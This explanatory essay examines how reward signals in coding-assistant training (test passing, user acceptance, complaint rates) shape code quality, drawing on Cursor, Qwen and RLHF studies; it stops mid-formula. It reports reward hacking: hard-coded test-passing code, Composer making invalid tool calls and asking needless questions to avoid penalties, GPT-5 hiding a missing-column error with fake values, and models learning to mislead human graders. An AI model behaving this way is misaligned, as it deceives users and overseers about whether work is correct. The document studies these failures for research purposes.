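# How Reward Signals and the Cost of Follow-up Requests Shape the Code That AI Assistants Write

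## How coding assistants are trained and what their reward measures

A coding assistant is a language model that writes or edits computer code on request. Developers call it an agent if it also runs commands, opens files and works through many steps alone. In part of the training for both, the model attempts a task, a program or a person gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The model gets this score soon after the attempt, but code that is hard to change causes extra work only when somebody has to change it, perhaps months later. Software researchers and AI companies have begun to ask how much the reward shapes the code, and whether the reward reflects that extra work at all.

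### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a large body of text and code. The model can pick up programmers' habits from this code, both tidy and untidy. Many developers then add a stage called midtraining. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), coding models such as Qwen3-Coder-Next, GLM-5 and Composer 2 trained at this stage on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and records of agents at work, which are rare in ordinary pretraining data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes last and is the only stage that uses a reward.

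Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the training stages of one commercial product. Cursor, which sells a code editor with its own assistant, started with Kimi K2.5, an existing model with about a trillion parameters, and trained it further on data that was mostly code. It added a short supervised phase on coding tasks and then ran RL on tasks that imitate real sessions in its editor. A habit in Composer 2's code could come from any of these stages, so the habit alone doesn't show that the reward caused it.

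RL for code often compares several attempts at the same task. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, each attempt $i$ in a group earns a reward $r_i$, and the training program computes its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

*COPO* (2025) describes how the method makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and attempts that score below it less likely. An agent may take hundreds of steps and get only one reward at the end. Cursor applies that reward to every token the model produced during the attempt. So if an attempt fails because of a single wrong comparison sign, the update also makes the well-named helper function in the same attempt less likely.

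### Tests, judgements and user behaviour

Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* and found that when code can run, the main reward is usually based on whether it compiles and passes its tests. For code completion, where the target may be a fragment that cannot run, researchers use substitutes such as similarity to a reference solution.

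*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how to turn a pull request, a proposed change to a code project, into a test-based reward. An automatic pipeline takes an accepted change and separates the fix from the tests that came with it. It restores the project to its state before the fix, then checks that the tests fail without the fix and pass with it. The agent gets the broken project and a description of the problem, and earns the reward if its own fix passes the tests.

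Grading by tests can produce two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong solution that passes, and a false negative is a correct one that fails, for instance because the tests require a detail (in one case a typo) that the description never mentioned. The tests run only on the final state of the project, so the steps the agent took to get there don't affect the reward.

Some developers reward the model only when its code passes every test, while others reward it according to the share of tests passed. Li, Liu and colleagues compared the two in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) and found that rewarding the share gives the model a signal more often but doesn't reliably improve it. The choice matters little for maintainability, because both rewards depend on what the program does and not on how it is written.

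Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brings human judgement into training. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they would pick. Training then raises the predicted score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that this reduces many considerations to one number, so surface traits that tended to win approval, such as an authoritative tone, can produce a high score. If an AI judge replaces the people, the reward misses whatever the judge misses. A judge could notice a tangled function, which an ordinary test cannot, but it may not do so in practice.

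Developers can also base the reward on what users do, such as keeping a suggestion, discarding it, or writing back to complain. They also combine sources; Cursor, for example, adds rewards for coding style and communication to the reward for correctness.

### What the number can miss

Maintainability is how easily people or agents can later understand, correct and extend code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) ties it to the international standard ISO/IEC 25010, which lists analysability and modifiability as parts of maintainability. For example, if the line `total = price * 1.2` is copied into twenty files, the code works until the tax rate changes, and then all twenty copies need editing. If the files use `total = price * (1 + VAT_RATE)` with a shared constant, only the value of `VAT_RATE` has to change.

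Wang and colleagues define reward misspecification as a reward's failure to preserve the order in which the designers would rank the outputs. Suppose the designers want a function that removes duplicates from a list, and they reward any code that passes `assert len(dedupe([3, 3, 1])) == 2`. A function that returns any two-element list earns the reward. Reward hacking means exploiting this kind of flaw, as `def dedupe(xs): return [0, 0]` does. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists such hard-coded solutions among its examples of known hacks.

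Both reflect Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people or programs start aiming at it. According to Wang and colleagues, a higher reward goes with better work at the start of training. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual outputs, where a higher reward no longer reliably goes with better work.

A working but tangled program fits neither code example well. The reward is misspecified, because it gives the program the same score as a tidy version that the reward's designers would have ranked higher. But the program passes legitimately, and few people would call it cheating. Such programs probably matter more for maintainability than outright cheating does.

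Passing programs do differ. Wakamatsu, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *PreMaQ*, gave 2,695 Python tasks to four open models, and at least two of the models solved 56.9% of them. Among the correct programs for the same task, the best and the worst lay 2.83 points apart on average on a ten-point code smell score, which counts an automatic checker's complaints per statement. On the hundred-point maintainability index the gap was 8.49. That index, which cannot fall below zero, is

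$$MI = 100 \times \frac{171 - 5.2\ln HV - 0.23\,CC - 16.2\ln LOC}{171}$$

where $HV$ (Halstead volume) reflects the program's size and vocabulary, $CC$ is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the code, and $LOC$ is the number of lines. Doubling the lines costs 6.6 points even if nothing else changes. One more path costs 0.13. The index is to a large extent a measure of length, then, and deserves some suspicion. The two scores do not even agree with each other: on the HumanEval+ benchmark they put the four models' correct programs in exactly opposite orders. A pass/fail reward gives all these programs the same number, whichever score one trusts.

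### Ten attempts at one task

A reward that doesn't measure the form of the code can still change it. For example, a model might make ten attempts at a task, each of which gets a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Five attempts are modular, with the work split into small functions, and the other five each use one long function.

| Form of the code | Attempts | Passing | Average reward | Distance from the group's mean |
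|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| One long function | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | +0.1 |

The group's mean is 0.5, so every passing attempt lies 0.5 above it and every failing one 0.5 below. The modular attempts get two pushes up and three down, the long ones three up and two down. After the update the long function is more likely, although no one asked for it. (In GRPO the division by the standard deviation, here also 0.5, doubles these figures and leaves their direction alone.)

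The difference between passing two out of five times and three out of five could easily be luck, which would cancel out over many tasks. Training would consistently favour long functions only if they passed slightly more often in general. If modular code passes more often, training would favour it for the same reason.

There is little evidence on how correctness relates to code quality. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) reports that programs which passed their tests scored somewhat better on maintainability than programs which failed. *Benchmarking the Titans* (2026) found practically no relation (a correlation of 0.075) between correctness and quality in 340 C# programs by four models. But the training calculation uses differences between one model's attempts at one task, and these studies pool many tasks. Differences in task difficulty could therefore affect their results, since an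 easy task may well yield code that is both short and correct.

The reward does not distinguish among attempts that pass. The two modular programs and the three long ones each get the same advantage of 0.5, regardless of how easy they will be to maintain. If all ten attempts pass, every advantage is zero and the method has nothing to learn from, as *NGRPO* (2025) notes for such uniform groups. Once a model passes a task every time, a test-based reward on that task therefore does not steer it toward either modular or long code.

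A bonus for style would break the tie, but its strength depends on whether the training algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all ten attempts pass and the five modular ones receive an extra 0.01. Their rewards are then 0.005 above the mean, and those of the five long ones are 0.005 below it. The standard deviation is also 0.005, so dividing by it gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for passing and failing in the first group. Cursor omits the division because it would greatly exaggerate small differences in behaviour among equally correct attempts.

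A drift similar to the one in the table happens in real training. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mixtures of worked mathematics solutions, some written as code and some in plain language. They then applied RL with a reward of 1 for the right final answer and 0 otherwise. The models quickly converged on a single format. At the start of one run, 62% of the answers were in one code format and 28% in another, but the rarer format took over within one pass through the training questions. A model first trained on only one collection of solutions even converged on one kind of quotation mark for its docstrings (the notes at the head of a function), which doesn't affect the answer.

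The most accurate format usually took over. But when the researchers doubled the amount of the competing format in pretraining, the less accurate one took over and overall accuracy fell. The models were tiny and did school mathematics, and the study did not examine maintainability. Still, training changed the format of their solutions even though the reward depended only on the answer.

### Effort moves to what the employer can measure

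Economists studied this problem long before AI developers did. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when employers could measure output and pay for it. They argued that pay also affects which tasks workers focus on. Critics of paying teachers by test scores, for example, feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and writing in favour of what the test covers. In a footnote, they describe a South Carolina teacher who gave the class the test answers in 1989, which is a human example of reward hacking.

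Their simplest proof concerns a building contractor who divides effort between something the client can measure, such as finishing on time, and something the client cannot, such as care over details. How tiring the work is depends only on the total effort, and the job is worthless without any care. If the client offers a bonus for speed, the contractor can earn more by moving effort from care to speed without working any harder, so care falls to zero. Under a fixed wage, the contractor will do a comfortable amount of work and divide it as the client asks, so the client does best to offer no bonus. In a variant closer to software, a worker produces output and also looks after a machine whose value nobody can measure. If the employer owns the machine, a bonus for output draws effort away from upkeep, so a fixed wage is again best.

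*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied the argument to the design of rewards for AI, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) turned it into a theorem about trained models. Each quality $i$ of the work has a true weight $w_i$. If the evaluation covers that quality, with reward weight $r_i$, the model behaves as if the weight were $\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i$. If the evaluation doesn't cover it, the effective weight is only $(1-\lambda)w_i$. Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation governs the model's behaviour in place of the designers' real aim. Suppose correctness and maintainability both have a true weight of 1, tests reward only correctness, with weight 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The effective weights are then 1 for correctness and 0.5 for maintainability. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the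 ideal split of effort between them is 50 to 50, but the actual split is 80 to 20.

That conclusion depends largely on the assumption that total effort is fixed, so more effort on passing tests leaves less for other work. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider the opposite case, in which work on one task makes the other easier, which strengthens the argument for rewarding the measurable task. Programmers often get a hard problem right because they split it into parts. If the same holds for language models, a reward for passing tests could also improve the structure of their code. The theory gives a good reason to look for neglected maintainability, but finding out whether it occurs requires experiments.

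The argument from timing does not depend on effort being limited. Each attempt ends when the tests run, so the reward doesn't account for changes someone will want later. Even perfect tests of the code's current behaviour would leave those out. Programmers call the result technical debt, meaning choices that save time now but make later work harder.

Two studies document this delay. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) traced 302,600 changes by AI assistants in public projects and found that 22.7% of the code problems it could track from those changes were still in the latest version. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from automatic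 checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%. Both increases lasted, and both slowed later work. Neither study examined how the models were trained, so neither shows that the reward caused these problems. Any tool that makes code easier to produce might have the same effects.

### Conditions in training and conditions of use

A reward acts during training, where it changes the model itself. Other conditions act when somebody uses the finished model: the wording of the instructions, whether the assistant can see the tests, and how expensive or tedious it is to send another message. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) calls the two situations identical in structure. A prompt is an imperfect stand-in for what the user meant, just as a reward is for what the designers wanted, and an assistant can satisfy either one literally without doing what was intended. The comparison describes this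 gap well but obscures a difference in causes, because a prompt doesn't change the model. A user who gets tidier code by rewriting the prompt therefore learns something about prompts, but nothing about the reward used to train the model.

In one comparison, Kadam tested the effect of instructions by keeping the models and tasks the same and varying whether the prompt asked for good quality. With a single call per task, asking for quality raised the number of problems that automatic checkers found, while complexity and AI judges' scores hardly changed.

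To show that a condition shaped the code, researchers need to vary that condition while holding the model and the task fixed. If the condition is a reward, they need to start from the same model and training tasks, change only the reward, and compare the resulting code. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) makes the reward function its main variable in this way. If the condition is part of how the assistant is used, they need to give the same trained model the same task under both versions of the condition. Liu and colleagues varied neither the reward nor the conditions of use, so their count can show how many problems there are but not what caused them. He and colleagues compared projects with and without a tool, which bears on the effect of adopting it. Comparing two commercial assistants can't isolate the effect of the reward, since they may also differ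 in size, pretraining data and much else.

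## Cursor's models, trained on what users do with the code

Cursor trains two of its models partly on how its own customers respond to them. Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Composer is the company's agent, which makes larger changes on request. The company's engineers have described both kinds of training, including two occasions on which Composer learned to avoid bad scores in ways they didn't want. (SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*.)

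### Tab and the accepted suggestion

Tab runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. If it shows a suggestion, the programmer can accept it with the Tab key or ignore it and carry on typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

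$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 0.25, so the model does best to show suggestions that have more than a one-in-four chance and otherwise to show nothing. For any reward $a$ and penalty $c$, the average is $ap - c(1-p)$, and the model should show the suggestion when

$$p > \frac{c}{a+c}$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the reward to the penalty. A reward of 3 and a penalty of 1 give the same threshold of 0.25, while equal amounts raise it to 0.5. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on the chance to jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

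There is an older way to hold back bad suggestions. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used a small separate model to score each situation from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. A filter like that leaves the model that writes the suggestions unchanged. Cursor wanted to change the Tab model itself, and used a policy gradient method, which rests on the formula

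$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $R(s,y)$ is the reward for output $y$ in situation $s$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid s)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces that output. Training follows this gradient, which makes outputs with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely. The formula holds only for outputs of the current model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and watch what users do with it, which takes one and a half to two hours.

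The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). If users of the old model accepted 30 out of 100 suggestions, users of the new one would accept about 30 out of 79. Most of the gain came from interrupting users about 21 fewer times, which is useful but isn't evidence that the accepted code got better.

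The reward can still affect which code the model suggests, because its average, $p - 0.25$, depends only on $p$, the chance of acceptance. Suppose a programmer is adding tax to a price. Tab could suggest `price * 1.2`, which we can assume programmers accept 55% of the time, or the shared constant `VAT_RATE` with the line that imports it, which they accept 40% of the time because it takes longer to read. The copied number earns 0.30 on average and the constant 0.15, so training favours the copied number. If programmers disliked copied numbers enough to accept the constant more often, the same reward would favour the constant. A reward for acceptance reflects whatever users care about when they press the key, before anyone has tried to change the code.

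Acceptance figures also respond to things that have nothing to do with the code. In one test in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's developers kept the model fixed and merely stopped the editor from showing a suggestion again after the user had ignored it. Users then dismissed 22.40% fewer suggestions. In another test, a new model and new editor settings reduced dismissals by 10.06%, while the amount of accepted text that stayed in the code went down, if anything. (Neither change was statistically significant once the developers corrected for the number of comparisons.)

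Copilot's developers used these live figures to compare versions, but the reward in training came from a language model that read the suggested edits and gave a yes-or-no verdict. Such a model can reject an edit that a hurried user would accept. The developers list correctness, necessity, ordering, validity and completeness among its criteria, but not ease of later change. They also adjusted the reward and the training data to reduce duplicated code.

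### Composer and the user's next message

An agent can change many files at once, and users often react to its work in words. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains why Cursor wanted to train on those reactions. Developers can simulate the computer an agent works on well, but the user who instructs it is much harder to simulate. Training on real sessions removes the need to simulate the user.

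Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from sessions with the current version of Composer. Cursor's software converts the users' actions into rewards, and the company adjusts the model's weights accordingly. It then tests the new version to make sure nothing has become much worse, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often. Dissatisfied follow-up requests, in which the user complains or asks for a correction, fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. The company did not publish the number of users or a margin of error.

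A test of this kind can show that the new version caused the changes, but it is weaker evidence about the code itself. The training rewards are based on user reactions like persistence and complaints, so one would expect both to improve. Persistence can also rise without any change in the model's coding ability. Suppose users keep 95% of an agent's edits on 60 easy tasks and 50% on 40 hard ones, or 77% overall. If the agent stops attempting 20 of the hard tasks, users keep about 84% of the remaining edits.

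*Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, explains how Cursor tests the software around the model. It describes a similar measure called the Keep Rate, which is the fraction of an agent's changes still in the user's code after fixed intervals. Heule and Katz reasonably treat manual corrections and repeated repairs as signs of a poor first answer, and a user who rewrites a tangled function the next day would lower the rate. But programmers also leave code alone because they are afraid to change it. Liu and colleagues found many problems from AI-written changes still in place, and a persistence measure would count the code containing them as a success.

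The same doubt applies when maintainers accept whole pull requests. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a study in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests by the agent Claude Code, and notes that quality could still decline as such changes accumulate over months.

Waiting longer before assigning the reward would help, but it is hard to combine with live training. Composer's users usually react within an hour of an edit. With a new version every five hours, a complaint made two months later could be about a model almost 290 versions old, and the policy gradient formula requires reactions to the current one. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer and clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit, but the intervals they describe are still only a few hours.

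### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned to exploit two gaps in its reward. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally threw away any training example that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail and thereby avoided a penalty for failing.

Suppose success earns +1 and failure −1. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of success earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by keeping examples with broken calls and counting them as failures. A broken call would then earn −1, less than the average for any attempt with some chance of success.

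The second gap was in how the reward treated questions. Part of the reward came from the edits that Composer made, so a reply without an edit couldn't be penalised for bad code. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further ones. Without a change, the share of replies with edits would have dropped steeply. The engineers noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward, after which the share stabilised.

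The Tab formula explains why this happens. Assume that an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, and that a question earns 0. An edit with probability $p$ of being kept earns on average

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

The model therefore does best to ask a question whenever $p$ is below 0.5. Tab has the same threshold when $a = c = 1$, but below it Tab shows no suggestion instead of asking a question.

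| Request | Chance that the user keeps the edit | Average reward for editing | Reward for asking | Better choice under this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy | 0.9 | +0.8 | 0 | Edit |
| Clear but difficult | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | Ask |
| Ambiguous but easy | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0 | Edit |

In the second and third rows, the model is rewarded for behavior that is wrong from the user's point of view. For example, in the second row, a user might ask the agent to rename a database field in forty files without breaking older programs that use it. The request is clear, and no answer from the user will make the work easier, yet the model gains by asking. In the third row, the model gains by guessing what the user meant, even though one question might settle it.

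A flat penalty for each question would reduce the number of questions without solving this problem. With a penalty of 0.4, the model asks only when $2p - 1$ is below −0.4, or $p$ is below 0.3. Its decision still depends on the chance of rejection and not on how much the answer would help, which determines whether a question is worth asking.

These values are only an illustration, because Cursor has not published its reward function, including how it weighs kept edits against complaints or exactly how it changed the treatment of questions. Still, the episode is fairly good evidence that a reward can change what an agent does. The habit grew during training, matched a known gap in the reward, and stopped growing when the engineers changed that reward. They had no parallel run with the old reward for comparison, but a coincidence seems unlikely given the timing.

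The change affected whether Composer wrote code at all. Nobody has reported whether the code it did write became easier or harder to maintain. A reward that penalizes rejected edits could discourage large clean-ups in particular, because an edit that merges twenty copies of a calculation into one changes twenty files and gives the user many reasons to reject it. This is an inference from the formula, and Cursor has not published data on it.

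User reactions are also not the only influence on Composer's code. In the simulated training for Composer 2, Cursor rewarded correct and succinct code that followed software engineering principles. Its engineers added further rewards when they saw unwanted habits, as when the model began to leave long passages of its reasoning in code comments. (They know that such measures can backfire too: a model may split code into needlessly small functions to please a complexity metric.) The one part of this reward that they published as a formula is a penalty for effort:

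$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

The quantity $x$ combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns that the agent used, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. With $k = 1$ and $q = 2$, chosen here for simplicity, the penalty is $x/(1+x)$. It rises by 0.17 when effort goes from one unit to two, but by only 0.01 when effort goes from nine to ten. The aim is to encourage quick answers to easy requests and more thought on hard ones. But searching for an existing function to reuse also counts as effort, and it adds the most to the penalty on a small task. Whether the rewards for good engineering outweigh that added penalty depends on numbers that Cursor has not published.

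For the next version, Cursor tried a method that can correct a single step of a long session. *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes a training program that inserts a short hint at the step where the model should have behaved differently. The program compares the model's output probabilities with and without the hint, and trains the model to act as if the hint had been there. Cursor used this method for several habits, including coding style. A developer who cares about maintainability can therefore write a hint about it without waiting for a user to complain.

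### What users mention and what they leave out

The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, has published more about the content of user reactions. For *The Verification Horizon*, the team collected conversations that senior software engineers at Alibaba had with a coding assistant during their daily work. The data contain 125,528 complete conversations and 535,737 rounds, each made up of one user message and the assistant's full response. A language model read each message and labelled the user's attitude to the previous response as positive, neutral or negative.

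After the opening message of each conversation, 76.6% of messages were neutral, 20.0% were negative (roughly 82,000 complaints) and 3.5% were positive (roughly 14,000 expressions of approval). When code works, users seldom praise it before moving on to the next thing.

Neutral messages are therefore the largest part of the data, and the two companies interpret them differently. Heule and Katz call a user's move to the next feature a strong signal that the agent did its job. Under Qwen's labelling rules, proceeding with the work doesn't count as endorsing it, and the labelling model should lean towards neutral when in doubt. Qwen isn't entirely consistent, though, because the same paper elsewhere gives a new requirement straight after an accepted result as an example of implicit approval. Under Cursor's reading, much of the 76.6% would count as success, and a tangled program that works would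 earn the same reward as a tidy one.

The labelling model also sorted the complaints into six categories:

| Reason for the complaint | Share of complaints |
|---|---|
| Error in carrying out the task | 56.6% |
| Misunderstanding of the request | 21.1% |
| Something left out | 8.9% |
| Changes the user didn't ask for | 6.3% |
| Slow or roundabout work | 4.9% |
| Poor communication | 2.1% |

Maintainability has no category of its own, but some of the sample complaints are about it. One user asked why the assistant had bypassed a method written for the purpose, and this was labeled as unrequested changes. Another objected that a fix listed software packages one by one, so the list would keep growing, and this was labeled as slow or roundabout work. If a message fits several categories, the rules put an execution error first, so a message that reports a crash and also objects to copied code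 counts as a crash report. The table therefore doesn't show how often the engineers complained about structure.

Half of the conversations ended within three rounds and 90% within eight. This leaves little time for anyone to discover that the code is hard to extend, unless the next request is to extend it.

If tidy and tangled code drew other complaints equally often, it would do no harm that users seldom mention structure. But suppose, using invented figures, that users complain about a visible bug in 22% of tidy answers and 20% of tangled ones, and that another 1% of tangled answers draw a complaint about their structure. If a complaint scores −1 and anything else scores 0, tidy code averages −0.22 and tangled code −0.21. Training would slowly favour tangled code, even though the only users who mentioned structure preferred tidy code. If 5% of tangled answers drew complaints about structure,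 training would favour tidy code instead. The result depends on how often users complain about structure, compared with any difference in how often they complain about visible bugs.

Qwen did not use a reward like this one. It trained on the recorded conversations with a method called Span-KTO. For each response $S$ that drew praise or a complaint, the method compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

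$$r(S) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(S \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(S \mid x)}$$

The two probabilities are each model's probability of the whole response given the context $x$, so $r(S)$ is positive if training has made the response more likely. The method raises $r(S)$, relative to a running average, for responses that users praised and lowers it for those they criticised. If the user's message was neutral, the method just trains the model to imitate the response.

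So this method teaches the model to write more code like the code nobody commented on. If the engineers accepted copied calculations without comment, the model would learn to copy calculations. A complaint about a wrong button colour also counts against the well-designed parts of the same response.

Qwen found that the method did make the model better at solving tasks than plain imitation of all the responses. The share of solved tasks rose from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from public projects, and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal benchmark. The criticised responses were also useful. Plain imitation of all the responses averaged 41.8% on three benchmarks. The average fell to 37.2% without the criticised responses, but rose to 44.4% when they were given slightly less weight than the others.

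This comparison varied how the training used the feedback, so it supports a causal claim, at least about solving tasks. The researchers also had a language model score the agents' behaviour on the same six kinds of fault found in the complaints. On tasks that the model failed to solve, the efficiency score improved by 34.5% and the communication score by 26.5%. On solved tasks, no score improved by more than 6.8%. None of these scores measures how easy the code would be to change, so the effect on maintainability is unknown, even with more than half a million rounds of data.

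### Code that runs and gives wrong results

Jamie Twiss, who runs Carrington Labs, a maker of risk models for lenders, made a more serious criticism of training on user reactions in *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse* (IEEE Spectrum, January 2026). Twiss argued that newer models increasingly write code that runs without an error message but does the wrong thing, probably because training rewards code that users accept.

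The evidence comes from a small test. Twiss wrote a Python program that loads a table and adds 1 to a column called `index_value`, which the table doesn't contain. Python stops with an error that names the missing column. Twiss gave this error to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked for corrected code without commentary. Changing the code can't supply the missing data, so the most helpful answer draws attention to the missing column.

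GPT-4 ignored the ban on commentary in three of its ten answers and explained that the column was probably missing. It added code to report the problem in six others and repeated the original program in one. GPT-4.1 printed a list of the table's columns in nine of ten answers so the user could check. GPT-5 made the program run all ten times by adding 1 to the row number and storing the result as if it were the requested value. Twiss found a similar trend in Anthropic's Claude models, though the newer ones hid the problem only some of the time.

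A program like GPT-5's can do more damage than one that stops. If `index_value` was supposed to hold a price index, every later calculation would use row numbers instead, and the mistake might appear weeks later in another part of the project.

Twiss, who had no inside knowledge of how these models were trained, offered an educated guess that assistants were rewarded when users accepted code that ran, and that growing numbers of inexperienced users accepted code they couldn't check. The practices at Cursor and Qwen make this mechanism plausible. Heule and Katz count a pasted error report as a reliable sign that the agent failed, and the examples in *The Verification Horizon* include a bare Python error message that the labelling model marked as negative. An assistant that lets the program stop with an error would often get such a reply, while one that fills the column with row numbers may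 get no complaint from a user who doesn't inspect the table.

But the test can't distinguish this explanation from others. GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ in far more than their rewards, and a reward for passing tests could also teach a model to remove errors by any means. Twiss's instruction to return only code may have mattered too, since three of GPT-4's most helpful answers were helpful because they broke it. A newer model that follows instructions more strictly couldn't warn the user that way, although it could still have put the warning in the code, as GPT-4.1 did.

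A direct test would be to give the missing-column task to a model's versions from before and after training on user reactions. Cursor produces such pairs several times a day.

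## An experiment on human approval and less readable programs

Twiss could only guess how the companies had trained their models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model with a reward they chose, then measured how well people could tell its correct programs from its wrong ones. They also examined how readable the programs were, which few studies of rewards have done.

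For programming, the researchers used a small model, Deepseek-Coder-7B. It has about 7 billion parameters, less than 1% as many as the model Cursor started from for Composer 2. In the other half of the study, they trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions about stories. That half matters here mostly because critics later reran part of it and got a different result.

### Three scores for one program

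Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. True correctness is what the developers want. Human judgement is what a person with limited time believes about the program. The training reward is an automatic substitute for human judgement, used because paying people to judge every attempt a model makes in training would be too expensive.

The programming tasks came from APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. People wrote those tests without a time limit, so the researchers counted a program as truly correct if it passed all of them.

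The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute by hand. In a pilot study, their evaluators relied on simple tests of their own, about 2.4 per program, and avoided awkward inputs such as very large numbers. The training reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those that the untrained model passed in the most attempts. On a problem with 34 tests, a program could fail 32 of them and still earn the full reward.

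This crude rule matched the evaluators' judgements fairly well. Its correlation with human judgement was 0.59, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation between two evaluators judging the same program was only slightly higher, at 0.63. True correctness correlated with human judgement at 0.49, so the two tests predicted human judgement better than correctness did.

Despite the paper's title, the programming model's reward came from very weak tests rather than human feedback. No person read its code during training, so it could not have learned which kinds of code confuse a reader. Any loss of readability must be a side effect of something else.

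### Ten students with ten minutes per program

The researchers first trained Deepseek-Coder-7B to imitate the reference solutions of 2,148 APPS problems. They then trained it on 2,165 problems with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RL method, and compared the model before and after PPO.

The evaluators were students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. The researchers hired 20 and kept 10, after removing people who were careless or who submitted answers that looked like ChatGPT's. Students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run tests. They didn't know which model had written a program, and nobody judged the same problem twice.

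The students also had to state their confidence, which affected their pay. A correct verdict earned $9 with full confidence and $4 with 75% confidence, a wrong one earned $1 and $2 respectively, and "unsure" earned $2. If a student's verdict has a probability $q$ of being right, full confidence pays $9q + (1-q) = 1 + 8q$ dollars on average, and 75% confidence pays $4q + 2(1-q) = 2 + 2q$. Full confidence pays more whenever $q$ is above one sixth, so a student who cared only about money would always have claimed to be certain. Wen and colleagues warn against reading the confidence figures as probabilities. The scheme still rewarded correct verdicts, and the main results depend on the verdicts. A program counted as approved if the student's confidence in it was above 50%.

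After training, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, although the share of correct programs had hardly changed.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts by the students | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that the students approved (false positives) | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

An error rate of 45.7% is only slightly better than guessing at random. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort does not explain the errors.

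The figures also reveal which programs gained the extra approval. Let $c$ be the share of programs that are correct, $t$ the share of correct programs that students approve, and $f$ the share of wrong programs that they approve. Then

$$\text{approval} = ct + (1-c)f \qquad \text{error} = c(1-t) + (1-c)f$$

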